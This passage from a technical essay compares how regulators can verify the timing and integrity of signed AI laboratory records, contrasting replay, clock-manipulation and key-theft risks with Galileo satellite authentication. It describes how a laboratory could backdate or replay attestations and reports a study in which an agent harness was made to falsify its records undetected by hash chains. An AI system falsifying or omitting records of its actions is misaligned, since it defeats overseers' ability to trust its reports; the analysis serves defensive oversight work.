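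This replay could succeed even with a correct clock. The manifest includes its creation time, but the checks Dhekne describes compare the hash, the tag and the software versions, not the time. Dhekne expected the result and presents it as a known limit. To prevent replay, Dhekne suggests a trusted record of versions, a counter that only increases, a timestamp from a trusted authority or a transparency log.

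Formal analysis supports using nonces. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which covers attestation of client applications, models a verifier that accepts evidence only if it contains a nonce the verifier issued and has not already accepted. Replayed evidence can't pass under these rules. But a real verifier has to implement them, and Sokolov found one that never compared the nonces.

### Five arrangements compared

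There is no direct test, so the comparison below is an inference from the following assumptions. The laboratory is being examined, and it dates its own records. Nobody can break the signature scheme, issuers have revoked any stolen keys, and the verifier carries out its checks correctly. Any outside time-stamping authority is honest and has a correct clock. A forged record here means one signed by someone who has no right to use the key, so it does not include a false statement that the laboratory signs itself.

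| Arrangement | Can an old record pass as current? | Can a late record pass as early? | Can a forged record pass as genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier has its own sound clock | Only if the laboratory signs the old result again with a new date | Yes, unless the record had to arrive by a deadline | No |
| The laboratory sets the verifier's clock | Yes | Yes, even with a deadline | Only with an expired or revoked key |
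| The reader has only the record's own timestamps | Yes, if the laboratory has changed the date and signed again | Yes | Only with an expired or revoked key |
| The verifier sends a nonce | An old signature can't, but an old result with a new signature can | The signature can't, but the test it describes can | Only with an expired or revoked key, and only if the verifier's clock is slow |
| A third party timestamps the signature | Yes, because an old record can get a new timestamp | No | No, if the reader compares the timestamp with the date of revocation |

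With a sound clock, the regulator knows when a record arrived, but not when the laboratory made it. If a report dated 3 March arrives in September, the regulator can see that the date is about six months old, but can't tell whether the laboratory wrote the report in March or in August. A filing deadline of 15 March would help, because the regulator's own note of the arrival time would show that the report existed by then.

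A verifier that sets its clock over a network should also be careful not to reveal the clock's reading. Anderson and colleagues warn that a request to a time server can disclose this reading, which would help an adversary find receivers whose clocks are slow. They consider this a danger for receivers that keep operating when the time server doesn't answer.

The second arrangement meets every condition for the Galileo failure. It could arise if a regulator ran its checking software on the laboratory's machines or took the time from the laboratory's network. The deadline would then offer no protection, because the regulator could record a report filed in May as arriving in March. The regulator might also treat an old revocation list as current.

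Bettinger and colleagues found that the host can distort an SGX enclave's clock, so running the regulator's software in an enclave on the laboratory's machines would not remove the problem.

A reader who has only the record's own timestamps can check their order and whether the intervals between them are plausible. If the laboratory moves every date by six months, neither changes. The shift cancels out as it did in the Galileo case, but here the laboratory supplies both times, so it doesn't need access to anyone's clock. Putting the entries in an append-only log doesn't help if the laboratory runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about organisations that keep records of their own AI agents. Such a log may reveal later changes, but readers still have to trust its operator.

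A nonce lets the verifier judge whether a signature is new without relying on the stated date. But it doesn't show when the test was run, and the verifier still needs a roughly correct clock to tell whether the signer's certificate has expired. A nonce therefore doesn't stop someone with an expired key from answering a verifier whose clock is years slow.

A third party's timestamp prevents backdating but doesn't show that a record is new. A laboratory can get a September timestamp for a March report, and a reader who mistakes the timestamp for the test date will think the result is current. A hash published in advance has the same limit. Including a beacon value in the signed record would also give an earliest date for the signature.

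### How AI records differ from satellite messages

A slow clock does more damage to a Galileo receiver than it would to a regulator checking signatures, because Galileo discloses its keys while a laboratory keeps its private key secret. A regulator whose clock is six months slow may accept an old report, but an outsider still can't forge the laboratory's signature on a made-up one.

Expired and revoked keys are the main exception. The Debian keys show how a signature that was once hard to forge can become easy to forge. Similarly, someone who stole a key in July could sign a report dated March, and a regulator whose clock still read June would see no reason to reject the key. An outside timestamp from March would distinguish the genuine report from one the thief produced later.

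Records protected by tags are weaker for a different reason. In another of Dhekne's tests, the library accepted a replacement model from someone who legitimately held the shared key, and a correct clock would not have prevented this.

The larger difference is that a laboratory signing an AI record may benefit from a false one. Galileo's satellites can be trusted, and the danger comes from someone who interferes with the signal or the clock. A reliable clock on the receiver's side therefore solves most of Galileo's problem with old data, but only a small part of the regulator's problem.

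In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested records from a dishonest writer. They studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what the agents do. They gave one harness a hash chain for its records and made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check every time because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

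Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without modification, its records left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the harness. In runs where they had fixed all the rules in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. When they asked AI models to find alterations from the harness's record alone, the model they rated best found only about half.

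These experiments concerned the records' contents, not their dates, but the reasoning also applies to dates. A laboratory's own timestamp becomes much better evidence if someone else noted when the record arrived. That party has to be independent, because a laboratory that kept both records could make them agree.

AI records also usually allow more time for someone to notice an error. A Galileo receiver can be in danger when its clock is half a minute slow. A regulator that accepts reports up to 30 days old would accept the March report in September only if its clock were about five months slow. People would probably notice such an error on a computer they use every day, as they noticed the failure of the naval time servers. But some AI attestations are meant to be only minutes old, and software may check them without human involvement. The margin for clock error is then closer to that of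 Kerberos, and a small error could pass unnoticed.

Signatures, unlike Galileo's tags, also make it easy to discover a mistake later. A regulator that keeps the laboratory's signed report can check it again with a correct clock and see that it was too old. By then, though, the regulator may already have allowed the laboratory to release the model.
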